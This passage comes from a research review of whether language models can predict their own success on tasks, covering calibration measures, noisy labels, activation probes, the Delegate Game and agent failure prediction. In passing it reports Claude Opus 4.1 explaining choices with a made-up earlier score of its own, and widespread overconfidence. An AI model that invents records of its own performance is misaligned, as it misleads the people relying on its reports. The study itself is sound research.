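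Medical researchers also see this effect in the same measure, which they call the *c-statistic*. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a heart disease prediction model tested on several groups of patients. Its c-statistic was about 0.05 higher for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of the patients' ages. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* warns that a change in the c-statistic can come from the mix of patients or from worse predictions, and that researchers can't tell which from a single test. A low AUROC on borderline tasks is therefore weak evidence that a language model has poor self-knowledge, unless researchers compare it with what a perfect judge would score on the same tasks.

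In the extreme case of repeated attempts at a single task, an estimate made in advance is the same for every attempt, so its AUROC within that task is exactly 0.5.

High scores on a mixed set of tasks can hide this, as Bulut (2026) showed in *It's the Problem, Not the Path* with 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics problems. He predicted whether each answer was right using only the results of other attempts at the same problem, usually just one, and reached an AUROC of 0.87. In a related test on a smaller model, a probe of the model's internal activations, taken almost at the start of an attempt, scored 0.85 across problems but 0.50, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem. The probe could detect which problems were hard but could not predict which attempts at a given problem would fail.

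### Noisy labels

To train or test an estimator, researchers usually measure p with a pass rate. Its typical error, √(p(1 − p)/N) for N attempts, is also largest at the boundary:

| Attempts per task | Typical error at p = 0.5 | Typical error at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 10 points |
| 30 | 9 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 3 points |

Kadavath and colleagues used 30 attempts per question. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 for their smaller models but only five for the largest, because each attempt was expensive. Estimating the success rate on a borderline task takes about 26 attempts to match the precision that five attempts give on a task the model solves 95% of the time.

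An estimator that trains directly on pass rates can still learn p despite this noise, but it needs more examples near the boundary.

Turning pass rates into yes-or-no labels causes more error, especially for borderline tasks. Suppose researchers label a task "solvable" if more than half of the attempts succeed. A task with a true success rate of 0.6 should get that label, but it will be mislabeled 32% of the time with five attempts and about 10% of the time with 50. A task with a true success rate of 0.95 will be mislabeled only about 0.1% of the time with five attempts.

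Wrong labels also make a good estimator look worse in tests. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that if a share f of the labels is flipped at random, an AUROC of A becomes A(1 − 2f) + f. With 20% of the labels flipped, an estimator that would score 0.90 on correct labels would score 0.74, while one that guesses at random would stay at 0.50.

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable such labels are. They tested a small model twice on 1,023 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem each time, and labelled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. Of the problems labelled hard in either test, 80% were labelled hard in both. They calculated that this overlap would fall to 63% with eight attempts per problem, and that reaching 90% would take about 242 attempts.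 Most of the disagreement involved problems with pass rates near the chosen threshold of 10%, rather than near 50%.

The unstable labels did not clearly harm training. Chakma and colleagues trained models after removing one of two versions of the hard set. Removing one version lost 5% of the useful training signal and removing the other lost 28%, but the resulting models differed by less than one point in accuracy. The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size, and it trained models to solve problems rather than to predict their own success.

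A task can also look borderline after only a few attempts when it isn't. Bulut ran four more attempts on each of 148 cases in which a small model had succeeded in one, two or three of its first four. Over all eight attempts, 55 cases had at most two successes and 38 had at least six. Only the remaining 55, about a third, still looked borderline, with three to five successes.

If noisy labels were the main obstacle, less random outcomes should be easier to predict. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggested that this is why their probes predicted a model's single most likely answer better than the majority vote of five random answers. But only one of the three models they compared fits that explanation, with an AUROC of 0.84 for the single answer and 0.76 for the vote. The scores were almost equal for the second model, and the vote was much easier to predict for the third, at 0.85 versus 0.68.

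### When the setup changes

Suppose a slightly better prompt has the same effect as lowering every task's difficulty by half a unit. A success probability of 5% becomes 8%, 50% becomes 62% and 95% becomes 97%. An estimate that was right for the old prompt is now 12 points too low for the borderline task, but only two or three points too low for the other two. The same problem arises when a model has to estimate its chances without information about which tools or reasoning budget it will have.

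Larger changes give some support for this. *CoT2-Meta* (2026) compared one plain attempt with a method that searches through several lines of reasoning, on 500 mathematics problems:

| Problems | Plain attempt | With search | Gain | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 95% | 14 points | 1.5 |
| Medium | 43% | 80% | 37 points | 1.7 |
| Hard | 29% | 55% | 26 points | 1.1 |

Measured in log-odds, the Rasch model's scale of difficulty, the method helped about as much on easy problems as on medium ones. Most of the difference between the two gains in percentage points comes from the shape of the curve. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found a similar pattern in models that newer ones have long since surpassed. Extended reasoning made the most difference on puzzles of medium complexity, and little or none on the simplest and the most complex.

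In *BeyondBench* (2025), however, the gains from more reasoning kept growing with difficulty, from at most 13 points on easy tasks to as much as 42 points on hard ones. This can still fit the Rasch model if the improvement in ability is large. An improvement of three units raises the success rate on a task from 5% to 51%, so large improvements help most on tasks that start well below the boundary.

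Other changes do almost nothing, or affect only some models. Bulut raised the reasoning budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens (pieces of text). One small model went from solving none of its harder problems to solving 79% of them, while another stayed at 10% to 12%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models on 642 coding tasks with three different sets of tools, and accuracy barely changed for two of the models. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between the sets of tools explained only 0.3%. None of these experiments both made small changes and sorted the tasks by their original pass rates, so the argument that small changes matter most near the boundary rests mainly on arithmetic.

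### Why none of this predicts bias

All six arguments are compatible with estimates that are right on average at the boundary. If judged difficulty is as likely to be too high as too low, the errors cancel out at p = 0.5. With normally distributed errors of one unit, the average estimate for such a task is exactly 50%. The average is about 93% for a task with a p of 95%, and about 7% for one with a p of 5%, because probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Random error therefore produces a small bias on easy and hard tasks and none at the boundary. A bias that is largest near the boundary would require lift, with most of the errors in the same direction.

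The arguments about outcome noise and lost contrast hold for any judge, because they concern the tasks and not the estimates. The argument from steepness requires further assumptions. One is that success follows a logistic curve, but other curves give similar results. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25% and 95% becomes 90%. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this curve is steepest where the chance of success is 37% and almost as steep at 50%. Zhao reports that Toby Ord, who proposed the idea, has since concluded that it probably doesn't describe AI agents. Still, any curve that levels off at both ends must be steeper somewhere in between, though not necessarily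 at 50%.

The more doubtful assumption is that a model misjudges difficulty by about the same amount on every task. It might make much larger mistakes on hard tasks, perhaps because it doesn't notice an obstacle that will make it fail. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task but underrates the task's difficulty by three units, it will estimate that chance at 51%. That is an error of 46 percentage points, twice as large as the error from misjudging a borderline task by one unit.

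## Do measurements show that estimates are worst near the boundary?

Only experiments can show whether models misjudge borderline tasks more than hard or easy ones. A proper test would work as follows:

1. Choose one model with fixed settings and tools, and have it attempt every task many times.
2. Ask the model for its chance of success in separate conversations, several times per task, and average the replies.
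3. Use some of the attempts to sort the tasks by pass rate.
4. Use the other attempts to measure how far the estimates are from the model's success probability, p, in each group.

Researchers should ask for the estimate and the attempt in separate conversations, because a model that has just answered may judge that answer instead of its chance of success on the task. They should also sort tasks by their individual pass rates, because a set of "medium" problems with an average success rate of 50% may contain no borderline ones.

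The scoring has to use fresh attempts because luck affects how cases are sorted. In Bulut's study, 148 cases looked borderline after four attempts, but only 58% of them had mixed results again in the next four.

Too few attempts can also create a false peak in error at the boundary, because measured pass rates are least accurate there. Even estimates that matched the true pass rate p exactly would seem furthest off on borderline tasks. Researchers can correct for this by splitting the scoring attempts into two batches, with pass rates a and b. For an estimate s, the average of (s − a)(s − b) is (s − p)², because the chance errors in the two batches are independent. If s is 70% and p is 50%, the average is 0.04, the square of the true 20-point error, however small the batches are.

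The test also needs many tasks. If estimates for single borderline tasks are typically off by 30 points, the average bias across 20 such tasks has a standard error of about 7 points.

### The closest studies

A brief search of recent papers found no study that follows all four steps, though one may exist. *Blind Spots* comes closest because it uses repeated attempts and separate estimates. But its confidence results are averages over whole task sets, so they don't show how the estimates compare with p near the boundary.

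A finer analysis could use the results of individual attempts. On the easier set of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42% of its attempts but solved 85 tasks at least once. It could have solved at most 42 of them on every attempt, so at least 43 had mixed results.

Li and colleagues also had most of the data the test needs. They sampled ten answers to each version of a medical case and separately collected estimates made in advance. Since the versions of a case differ only in the evidence they include, they could check whether a model's estimate changed when its success rate did. Changes in Kimi K2.6's verbalized confidence had a correlation with changes in its success rate of 0.25 on one set of cases and 0.37 on another. Chance errors in the success rates lower these figures somewhat. The estimates seem to follow changes in p only loosely, but the main results combine all levels of difficulty,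 so they don't show whether this is worse at the boundary.

Yes-or-no decisions can also help locate the boundary. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had small open models choose between solving a problem and handing it to a stronger model. They compared each choice with five attempts at the problem. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a science question if at least three were. The boundary, where a problem has an even chance of counting as solvable, is therefore at a p of 13% for mathematics and 50% for science.

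Before any training, the models tended to take on problems they couldn't solve. Three of the four Qwen3 models made the same choice so often that the researchers couldn't calculate one of their measures. A model that always chooses to solve the problem misjudges every problem it can't solve, including those far beyond its ability, so its mistakes don't cluster at the boundary.

### Known, weakly known and unknown facts

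In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models about 791,060 facts related to Arab culture, in both Arabic and English, and sampled eight answers to each question. They called a fact *known* if at least 75% of the answers were right, *weakly known* if at least 25% were, and *unknown* otherwise. The weakly known facts are roughly the borderline ones. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language.

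A single answer gave the same label as all eight for about 99% of unknown facts, but for only 57% to 79% of the other facts. With four answers, agreement on the other facts rose to between 88% and 94%. The researchers concluded that separating known from weakly known facts takes at least four answers.

Part of this contrast comes from the labels. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can only label a fact as known or unknown and mislabels every weakly known fact. The agreement with four answers is also inflated, because those four were among the eight that set the label.

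For a fairer check, the researchers drew eight new answers from Gemma 4 12B for each of 5,004 facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the unknown facts and 93.3% of the known ones, but only 59.6% of the weakly known ones.

Chance alone could explain much of that instability. If a model gives the right answer exactly half of the time, a test of eight answers will label the fact weakly known 82% of the time. That falls to 63% at a success rate of 25% and 32% at 75%. Some hard facts also get the label by luck. A fact with a 5% success rate has a 6% chance of getting it, and hard facts are by far the most common. The retest shows that measuring p takes many answers for borderline facts, but not that models misjudge those facts, because nobody asked the models for estimates.

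Aijaz and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a model knew a fact, using its activations before it answered. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95 on three models, but they only had to separate known facts from facts that the model got wrong all eight times. The researchers left out the weakly known facts, which would have been the hardest to classify.

Their comparison between models suggests why the boundary might be difficult to locate. Models from different families failed on largely the same facts but overlapped less in the facts they knew. Of the facts that at least one model in a pair didn't know, 75% to 91% were unknown to both, but of the facts that at least one knew, only 16% to 61% were known to both. An estimator could therefore identify many unknown facts from what language models generally don't know, but it would need information about a particular model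 to find that model's boundary.

This argument is limited because two large sets overlap a great deal by chance, and the overlap between known facts was further above chance than the overlap between unknown ones. Obscurity, measured by a topic's page views, was also a poor guide to what a model knew, separating known from unknown facts with an AUROC of at most 0.60.

### Difficulty ratings on an economics exam

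In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) did collect judgments from the models. He gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one answer that a grader could check. In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models attempted the plain version of each problem ten times, five of those times with a request to explain the answer.

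The table groups each model-problem pair by the model's rating. The last column is calculated from the two before it and excludes pairs in which the model failed all ten attempts.

| Difficulty rating | Right answers | Never solved | Right answers, excluding never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 67% | 14% | 78% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 68% | 13% | 78% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59% | 20% | 75% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38% | 42% | 66% |

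The models recognised many of the hardest problems, but their ratings were otherwise a poor guide to success. They did as well on problems they rated 5 or 6 as on those they rated 2 or 3. Most of the fall in the bottom row comes from problems the models never solved. Among problems they solved at least once, the success rate fell only from 78% to 66% between the easiest and hardest ratings.

One would expect this pattern if models could recognise tasks far beyond them but couldn't tell borderline tasks from easy ones. Akimitsu grouped the problems by rating instead of pass rate, so the result doesn't test this directly. The ratings also aren't probabilities, and a model may have rated how hard a problem would be for a student. The correlation between ratings and success was only −0.19, but pooling 38 models probably weakened it, since a 6 from one model may mean the same as an 8 from another.

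In a second version of each problem, Akimitsu added a passage of a few dozen words that looked relevant but wasn't needed. This lowered the share of right answers from 67% to 49% on the problems rated easiest, and from 38% to 32% on those rated hardest. The drop was smaller on the hardest problems partly because many of them were never solved even without the passage. The models did not rate the altered problems as harder on average. They rated them 0.18 points easier, a difference that could be due to chance.

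### Self-imposed limits and expected errors

Another approach is to check whether a model judges the same borderline tasks consistently. *Line of Duty* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) had five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write tasks near the limit of their abilities. Half were supposed to be feasible, and half infeasible for a stated reason, such as missing context or too much computation. Each model later received 800 of its own tasks and either answered each one or declared it infeasible. Even in the best case, the later judgment matched the original one on only 80% of the tasks.

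This inconsistency is weak evidence about the boundary between easy and hard tasks. Kale and Nadadur had no comparison set of plainly easy or impossible tasks, on which the models might have been just as inconsistent. They also counted it as a disagreement when a model called a task infeasible both times but gave different reasons, and some of the reasons, such as malicious intent, have nothing to do with ability. Since they measured only consistency, their results don't show which of the two judgments was more accurate.

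When tasks were difficult because of the expertise, computation or logic they required, the models often wrote a task as feasible and then declared it infeasible, but seldom did the reverse. This suggests that the models were overconfident when writing the tasks, though they may also have refused tasks they could have done.

Chen and colleagues instead compared stated confidence with the chance of error that they had calculated from the Rasch model. They showed each language model its answer to a medical question and asked how likely it was to be wrong. If e is the calculated chance of error and c is the stated one, their *latent confidence alignment error* is the average over all questions of:

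−e ln c − (1 − e) ln(1 − c)

Among the seven most able models, GPT-5 had the best score, 1.06 (lower is better), and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst, 4.13. A model that always estimated a 50% chance of error would score 0.69, better than all seven.

That comparison is too harsh, because the measure penalises a model for recognising that a particular answer is right. Suppose the calculated chance of error is 40%, but the model sees that this answer is right and puts the chance at 2%. Its score for the question is 1.58, although its judgment was excellent.

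Borderline questions would also score badly under this measure even if every estimate were exact. A model that states the calculated chance of error scores 0.69 when that chance is 50%, but 0.20 when it is 5%. Chen and colleagues report averages over all the questions, so their results don't show where the estimates were worst. To find out, they could subtract the score an exact estimate would get on each question, then sort the questions by the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty.

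The scores improved when Chen and colleagues gave each model the average error rate of all the tested models on each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 4.13 to 1.59 (lower is better). The models had apparently not inferred from the questions alone how hard each one was for the tested models overall.

### Can anything predict which run will fail?

If p is one half, even a perfect estimate made in advance can't show which attempts will succeed, but something that happens during an attempt might. To look for such a signal, researchers can calculate the AUROC from pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, where one run succeeded and the other failed. Because the task is the same, its difficulty can't help the predictor tell the two runs apart.

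This measure gives the most weight to borderline tasks. A task with five successes and five failures contributes 25 pairs, one with nine successes and one failure contributes nine, and one that the model always solves contributes none.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) applied this measure to large collections of agent runs. In 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached an AUROC of 0.95 overall, though it can do no better than chance within a task.

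Predictors that used the record of the run did a little better within tasks as the run went on. Their AUROC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. For a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through all twenty turns.

Failures were generally easier to predict for weaker agents. Among 17 models on another set of tasks, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The researchers don't consider it proven that greater ability makes failures harder to predict, because the models also differed in other ways.

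Probes of internal activations did no better than the records of the runs. For two open models, the probes' AUROC within tasks averaged 0.51 during the first ten turns. The data for one of these models rule out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also calculated that, in one set of runs, stopping unpromising attempts early would let an agent solve more tasks on a fixed budget only if the predictions reached a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93.

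Bulut studied mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each. Near the start of an attempt, the probe did no better than chance at telling apart answers to the same problem, and it did no better at nine later points, up to 512 tokens into the answer. That probe had learned from differences between problems, so he trained another to ignore them. The second probe scored 0.56 after 32 tokens and 0.52 to 0.54 after that.

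The little signal mostly came from three of the 22 problems he examined, which the model got right about 89% of the time. In two of the three, failed answers were four to six times shorter than successful ones because the model sometimes answered without working through the problem. These early signs therefore appeared on fairly easy problems with an unusual kind of failure, not on borderline ones.

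Researchers built these predictors to monitor a run or read a model's activations, so they are not self-estimates, and a model's own estimate might reflect something the predictors missed. Still, the results suggest that the outcome of a borderline task is often undecided when the attempt begins.

### Gaps too large for the boundary

Some simpler experiments can settle the question of bias for particular models without repeated attempts. An estimate can be at most 50 points too high when p is 50%, but up to 100 points too high when p is zero. Suppose a model's estimates for a set of tasks exceed its success rate by more than 50 points on average. The gap can't exceed 50 points on tasks with p of 50% or more, so the average gap on the harder tasks must be even larger. This holds for any mixture of easy, borderline and hard tasks.

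Some models do have gaps that large. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with ten options each. The models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers.

Stronger models can have gaps of this size too. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, the estimates Gemini 3 Pro made before starting work were 77 points too high on average.

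The open conjectures studied by Khaitan and colleagues are just past the boundary of the model's ability. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's average estimate was 51 percentage points above its success rate. Because the model succeeded only nine times, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 56 points. The model was overconfident in all five ranges of estimates.

GLM-5.2's estimates in *Blind Spots* were 13 to 15 points too high on average. This smaller average gap doesn't show whether its bias was largest on borderline tasks or on hard ones.

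### Verdicts on noise, error and bias

The claim is right about noise, since single outcomes are hardest to predict when the probability of success is near one half. The signals researchers have found early in a run remove little of this uncertainty. Outcomes are somewhat easier to predict later in the run and for weaker agents.

The claim about *error* is false for models with average gaps above 50 points. An estimate for a task with a p of 50% can be off by at most 50 points, so these models' worst estimates are on tasks well below the boundary. For better calibrated models, the question is open. Large errors near the boundary are plausible because the ratings on the economics exam hardly separated problems that the models usually solved from those that they solved less often. But an estimator that gives every task 70% also fails to separate them, and it is off by 65 points on a task with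 a p of 5% and by 20 points on a task with a p of 50%.

Most of the evidence on *bias* goes against the claim. The large gaps above come from hard tasks, and Michael and colleagues also found the most overconfidence on the hardest questions in LifeEval, where the true chance of success is known. The averages in *Blind Spots* are consistent with lift, which would put the largest bias nearer the middle, but they don't establish it for any of the three models.

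## Do models consult their own abilities or the look of the problem?

A model could sensibly estimate its own chance of success in two ways. The *self-signal hypothesis* is that the estimate depends on something inside the model that varies with its competence, such as how readily it retrieves a fact. The *surface-cue hypothesis* is that the model judges how hard the question looks from its topic, wording, length and format, as any informed reader could without knowing which model will answer.

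Consulting its own abilities and judging by the look of the problem both give a model decent estimates for most tasks. The two methods give different estimates when appearance is a poor guide to ability, as on opaque tasks, where the outcome is stable but hard to foresee. A model may always know the birth year of one obscure painter and never that of another, because only the first painter's biography appeared often in its training text. A model that judges by appearance has to give both questions the same estimate. Appearance would also mislead it about a problem that looks hard but that it has learned to solve, or one that looks routine but contains a step it always gets wrong.

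A model can score well on an ordinary test by judging how hard the questions look, without consulting its own abilities. For example, two models might each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 40 right and the same 40 wrong, and each is the only one to answer ten of the other 20 correctly. A judge who knows nothing specific about either model might still recognise the 40 easy questions and the 40 hard ones, and give each of the other 20 a 50% chance of being answered correctly. The judge's AUROC for either model would be 0.98 across all 100 questions, but only 0.5 on the 20 where the models differ. A high score is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge unless researchers compare it with the score of a judge who has no access to the model.

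### How much the question gives away

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) trained a classifier to predict which questions Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The classifier worked from the output of sBERT, a text-analysis model with 22.7 million parameters, which is too small to store many facts. Its only information about Llama was which of the training questions Llama had answered correctly, yet its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions.

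Some of the cues are easy to identify. Llama did better in some fields than in others, so the topic alone helped predict whether it would answer correctly. Questions with two options are easier to get right by guessing. Faulty answer keys also make results more predictable. For example, "physics" is the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field in one question set, so a classifier can learn to expect "failures" on questions of that type.

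Removing these cues made success harder to predict. On the ParaRel dataset, Seo and colleagues trained the text-only classifier on some fields and tested it on others, and its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. A classifier that used Llama's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads the question, fell from 0.89 to 0.70. On HotpotQA, removing the two-option questions lowered the text-only score from about 0.7 to 0.55 and the activation score from 0.81 to 0.73.

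Seo and colleagues treat the remaining lead of the activations as a measure of self-awareness, which seems too generous. Llama 3 8B has several hundred times as many parameters as sBERT and captures the meaning of questions much better, so its activations may simply reflect more precisely how hard the question looks.

### Reading difficulty from activations

Lugoloobi and colleagues asked what kind of difficulty a model's activations represent. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, for every piece of text it reads. A *linear probe* multiplies each number in one such list by a weight and adds up the results. They trained their probes as follows:

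1. They gave the model a mathematics problem and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything.
2. They calculated the model's pass rate on the problem, from 50 attempts or, for GPT-OSS-20B, from five.
3. They chose the weights that best reproduced the pass rates on a set of training problems, with a penalty for large weights to discourage memorisation.
4. They repeated this for different layers and positions in the prompt, kept the version that did best on held-back problems, and tested it on new ones.

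They then trained a second set of probes on the same problems to predict how hard students had found them. The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 when the predicted order matches the actual order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The "words only" rows come from a simple statistical model that used only the words in each problem.

| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
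|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students, probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Difficulty for students, words only | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, words only | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Across all the models, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. A quick estimate based on a model's activations would therefore be more accurate about how hard the problem looks than about the model's own chance of success.

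The comparison somewhat disadvantages the success rates, because five attempts give a noisy pass rate, while the student scores come from large numbers of test-takers. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B also solved most of the problems on every attempt, so those problems all have a pass rate of 100% and can't be ranked by it. But noise from too few attempts can't explain the gap for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts at each problem.

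The activations contained information beyond how hard the problems are for people. At every level of effort, the probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted its failures better than the student scores did. That extra information could still be about what language models in general find hard, because Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't check whether another model's activations would have predicted the failures equally well.

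A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it when it writes an estimate such as "80%". GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning length seems to follow human difficulty, since the model wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

#### Does more reasoning make success harder to predict?

As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, Lugoloobi and colleagues report that its accuracy increased from 86.6% to 92.0% while the probes' AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. These figures cover different problems, however. The accuracy is for a set called MATH, and the AUROC is an average over MATH, GSM8K and 30 problems from AIME 2025. The separate results look quite different, and there is also a fourth set, AMC, which holds the problems with student scores:

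| Test problems | Accuracy, low to high effort | AUROC, low effort | AUROC, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000) | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.848 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.767 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.731 | 0.375 |
| AMC (2,975) | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.793 | 0.691 |

On MATH, the probe did as well at high effort as at low effort. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model failed only two problems at high effort. The AUROC of 0.375 therefore depends on where those two problems happened to rank.

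The same two problems explain another finding. A more flexible, non-linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, and Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still there in a less accessible form. But the non-linear probe beat the linear one only on AIME and did worse on MATH and GSM8K.

AMC is much better evidence of a decline, because it has nearly 3,000 test problems. Reasoning may be the real cause of the decline. The probe uses activations from before the reasoning begins, so its predictions can't reflect what happens later, and more happens when the model writes more.

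The drop in AUROC on AMC may have more ordinary causes. The AMC probes had only 640 training problems. At the accuracies in the table, roughly 250 of these would be failures at low effort but only about 100 at high effort, so the probe had fewer failures to learn from. MATH had 6,000 training problems, including nearly 500 failures at high effort, and its AUROC held up. The labels are also noisy because each problem had only five attempts, and the failures that remain at high effort may more often be due to chance. The words-only predictor declined on AMC too, from 0.69 to about 0.63, so the loss wasn't confined to the model's activations. Training the probes on equal numbers of failures at each level of effort would help to separate these causes.

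### Facts, sums and word problems

If a probe has only learned what difficult trivia looks like, it should fail on other subjects. *No Answer Needed* tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations over the trivia questions it got right and, separately, over those it got wrong. They then scored each new question by the position of its activations along the direction between the two averages.

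They compared this probe with two alternatives. One was a classifier trained on the same trivia results that used only an outside model's numerical summary of the question's text. The other was the model's own verbalized confidence. The table shows the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models:

| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Question text only | Verbalized confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
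| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Winners of Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text-only classifier did slightly better than the activation probe on trivia, but it got much worse on new factual subjects, so many of the cues it had learned must have been specific to trivia. The probe generalized better, though only moderately well to Olympic medals.

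None of the methods worked on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, probably because the features that go with success on a word problem differ from those that go with success on a trivia question. The probe did well on simple sums, so numbers alone were not the obstacle. The activations also contain information about success on word problems, since Lugoloobi and colleagues reached an AUROC of about 0.78 for one model when they trained a probe on GSM8K itself.

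A probe's success on new subjects still doesn't prove self-knowledge, because the probe may largely measure how famous the subject is. When Mistral 7B had to give birth years, the correct answers that the probe scored highest were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, whose dates any reader would expect a model to know. The probe also gave A. A. Milne a very high score, but the model got his birth year wrong by ten years.

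In this experiment, verbalized confidence left out much of the information that the probes found. On trivia it scored 0.57, only slightly better than chance, while the probe scored 0.78. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on simple sums, where its verbalized confidence scored 0.91, higher than the probe.

### Answer the question or hand it over

Models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about how confident people are, so a stated percentage may be an imitation of what someone would say. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided asking for one. The idea came from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can decline a trial when they are unsure. Ackerman's *Delegate Game* works like this:

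1. The model first answers every question in an ordinary test, which establishes which ones it gets right.
2. In the game, the prompt shows it 50 other questions, its own answers to them, and whether a fictional teammate got each one right.
3. For each new question, the model either answers or hands the question to the teammate. Its goal is the highest total for the team.
4. Ackerman then checks whether the model handed over the questions it had got wrong in the ordinary test.

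A model could play fairly well by handing over whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore calculated *partial correlations*, which measure how closely two things are related after removing the influence of other factors. Those factors included the question's subject or type, its length, its share of non-letter characters and, where available, human ratings of its difficulty. For models that reveal their probabilities, the factors also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would get the question right.

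After controlling for these cues, the partial correlation between getting a question right in the ordinary test and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. A correlation of 0.3 explains about 9% of the remaining variation in the choices. Many models had a correlation statistically distinguishable from zero, but few had one on all four sets.

A model can answer correctly without being sure, so Ackerman also measured uncertainty using the probabilities that some models gave to the options in the ordinary multiple-choice test. The more evenly a model spread its probability across the options, the less certain it was. The partial correlation between this uncertainty and the choice to delegate reached almost 0.5 for the best model. The models therefore responded to their own uncertainty more than the first measure suggests, but that uncertainty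 often did not predict well whether they were right.

#### Newer models and misleading cues

Newer and more capable models tended to have higher correlations. The trend was statistically significant on three of the four sets and narrowly missed significance on the fourth. But two of the newest models, GPT-5 without reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1, did poorly. GPT-5 rarely handed questions over, even to a teammate with a perfect record, so its choices could hide whatever it knew about its own chances. Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its choices by citing an earlier score of its own that wasn't in the prompt, which it put at 22% in one reply and 64% in another.

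The most direct evidence that models judge a task by its look comes from their use of surface cues. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation were misleading about the models' actual performance. For example, several models did better than average on factual questions with a numerical answer but were more likely to delegate them, presumably because such questions look hard. Together, surface cues often predicted the choice to delegate at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did.

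Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. Compared with their choices in the game, their replies depended more on surface cues and, in most cases, less on their internal uncertainty. Asking for a number, as most of the studies of verbalized confidence do, may therefore encourage a model to rely on surface cues.

The signal was rarely strong enough to be useful. A team does better than its stronger member alone only if the model hands over the right questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did so on any question set, gaining 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

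The self-signal is harder to interpret for two reasons. When models chose to answer in the game, they changed their answer from the ordinary test almost 30% of the time, so the earlier result was a noisy measure of what they could do, and the true relationship may be stronger. But even with the known cues removed, a question could look hard in some way that nobody measured, which would make the model both uncertain and inclined to delegate.

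### Can another model predict success equally well?

Comparing two models of similar ability controls for cues that researchers haven't identified, because both models see the same question. In a 2022 test by Kadavath and colleagues, one of two similar models had a small advantage in predicting its own successes, and the other had none. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made the same kind of comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained both models to predict, from the question alone, which questions in a broad multiple-choice test each would get right.

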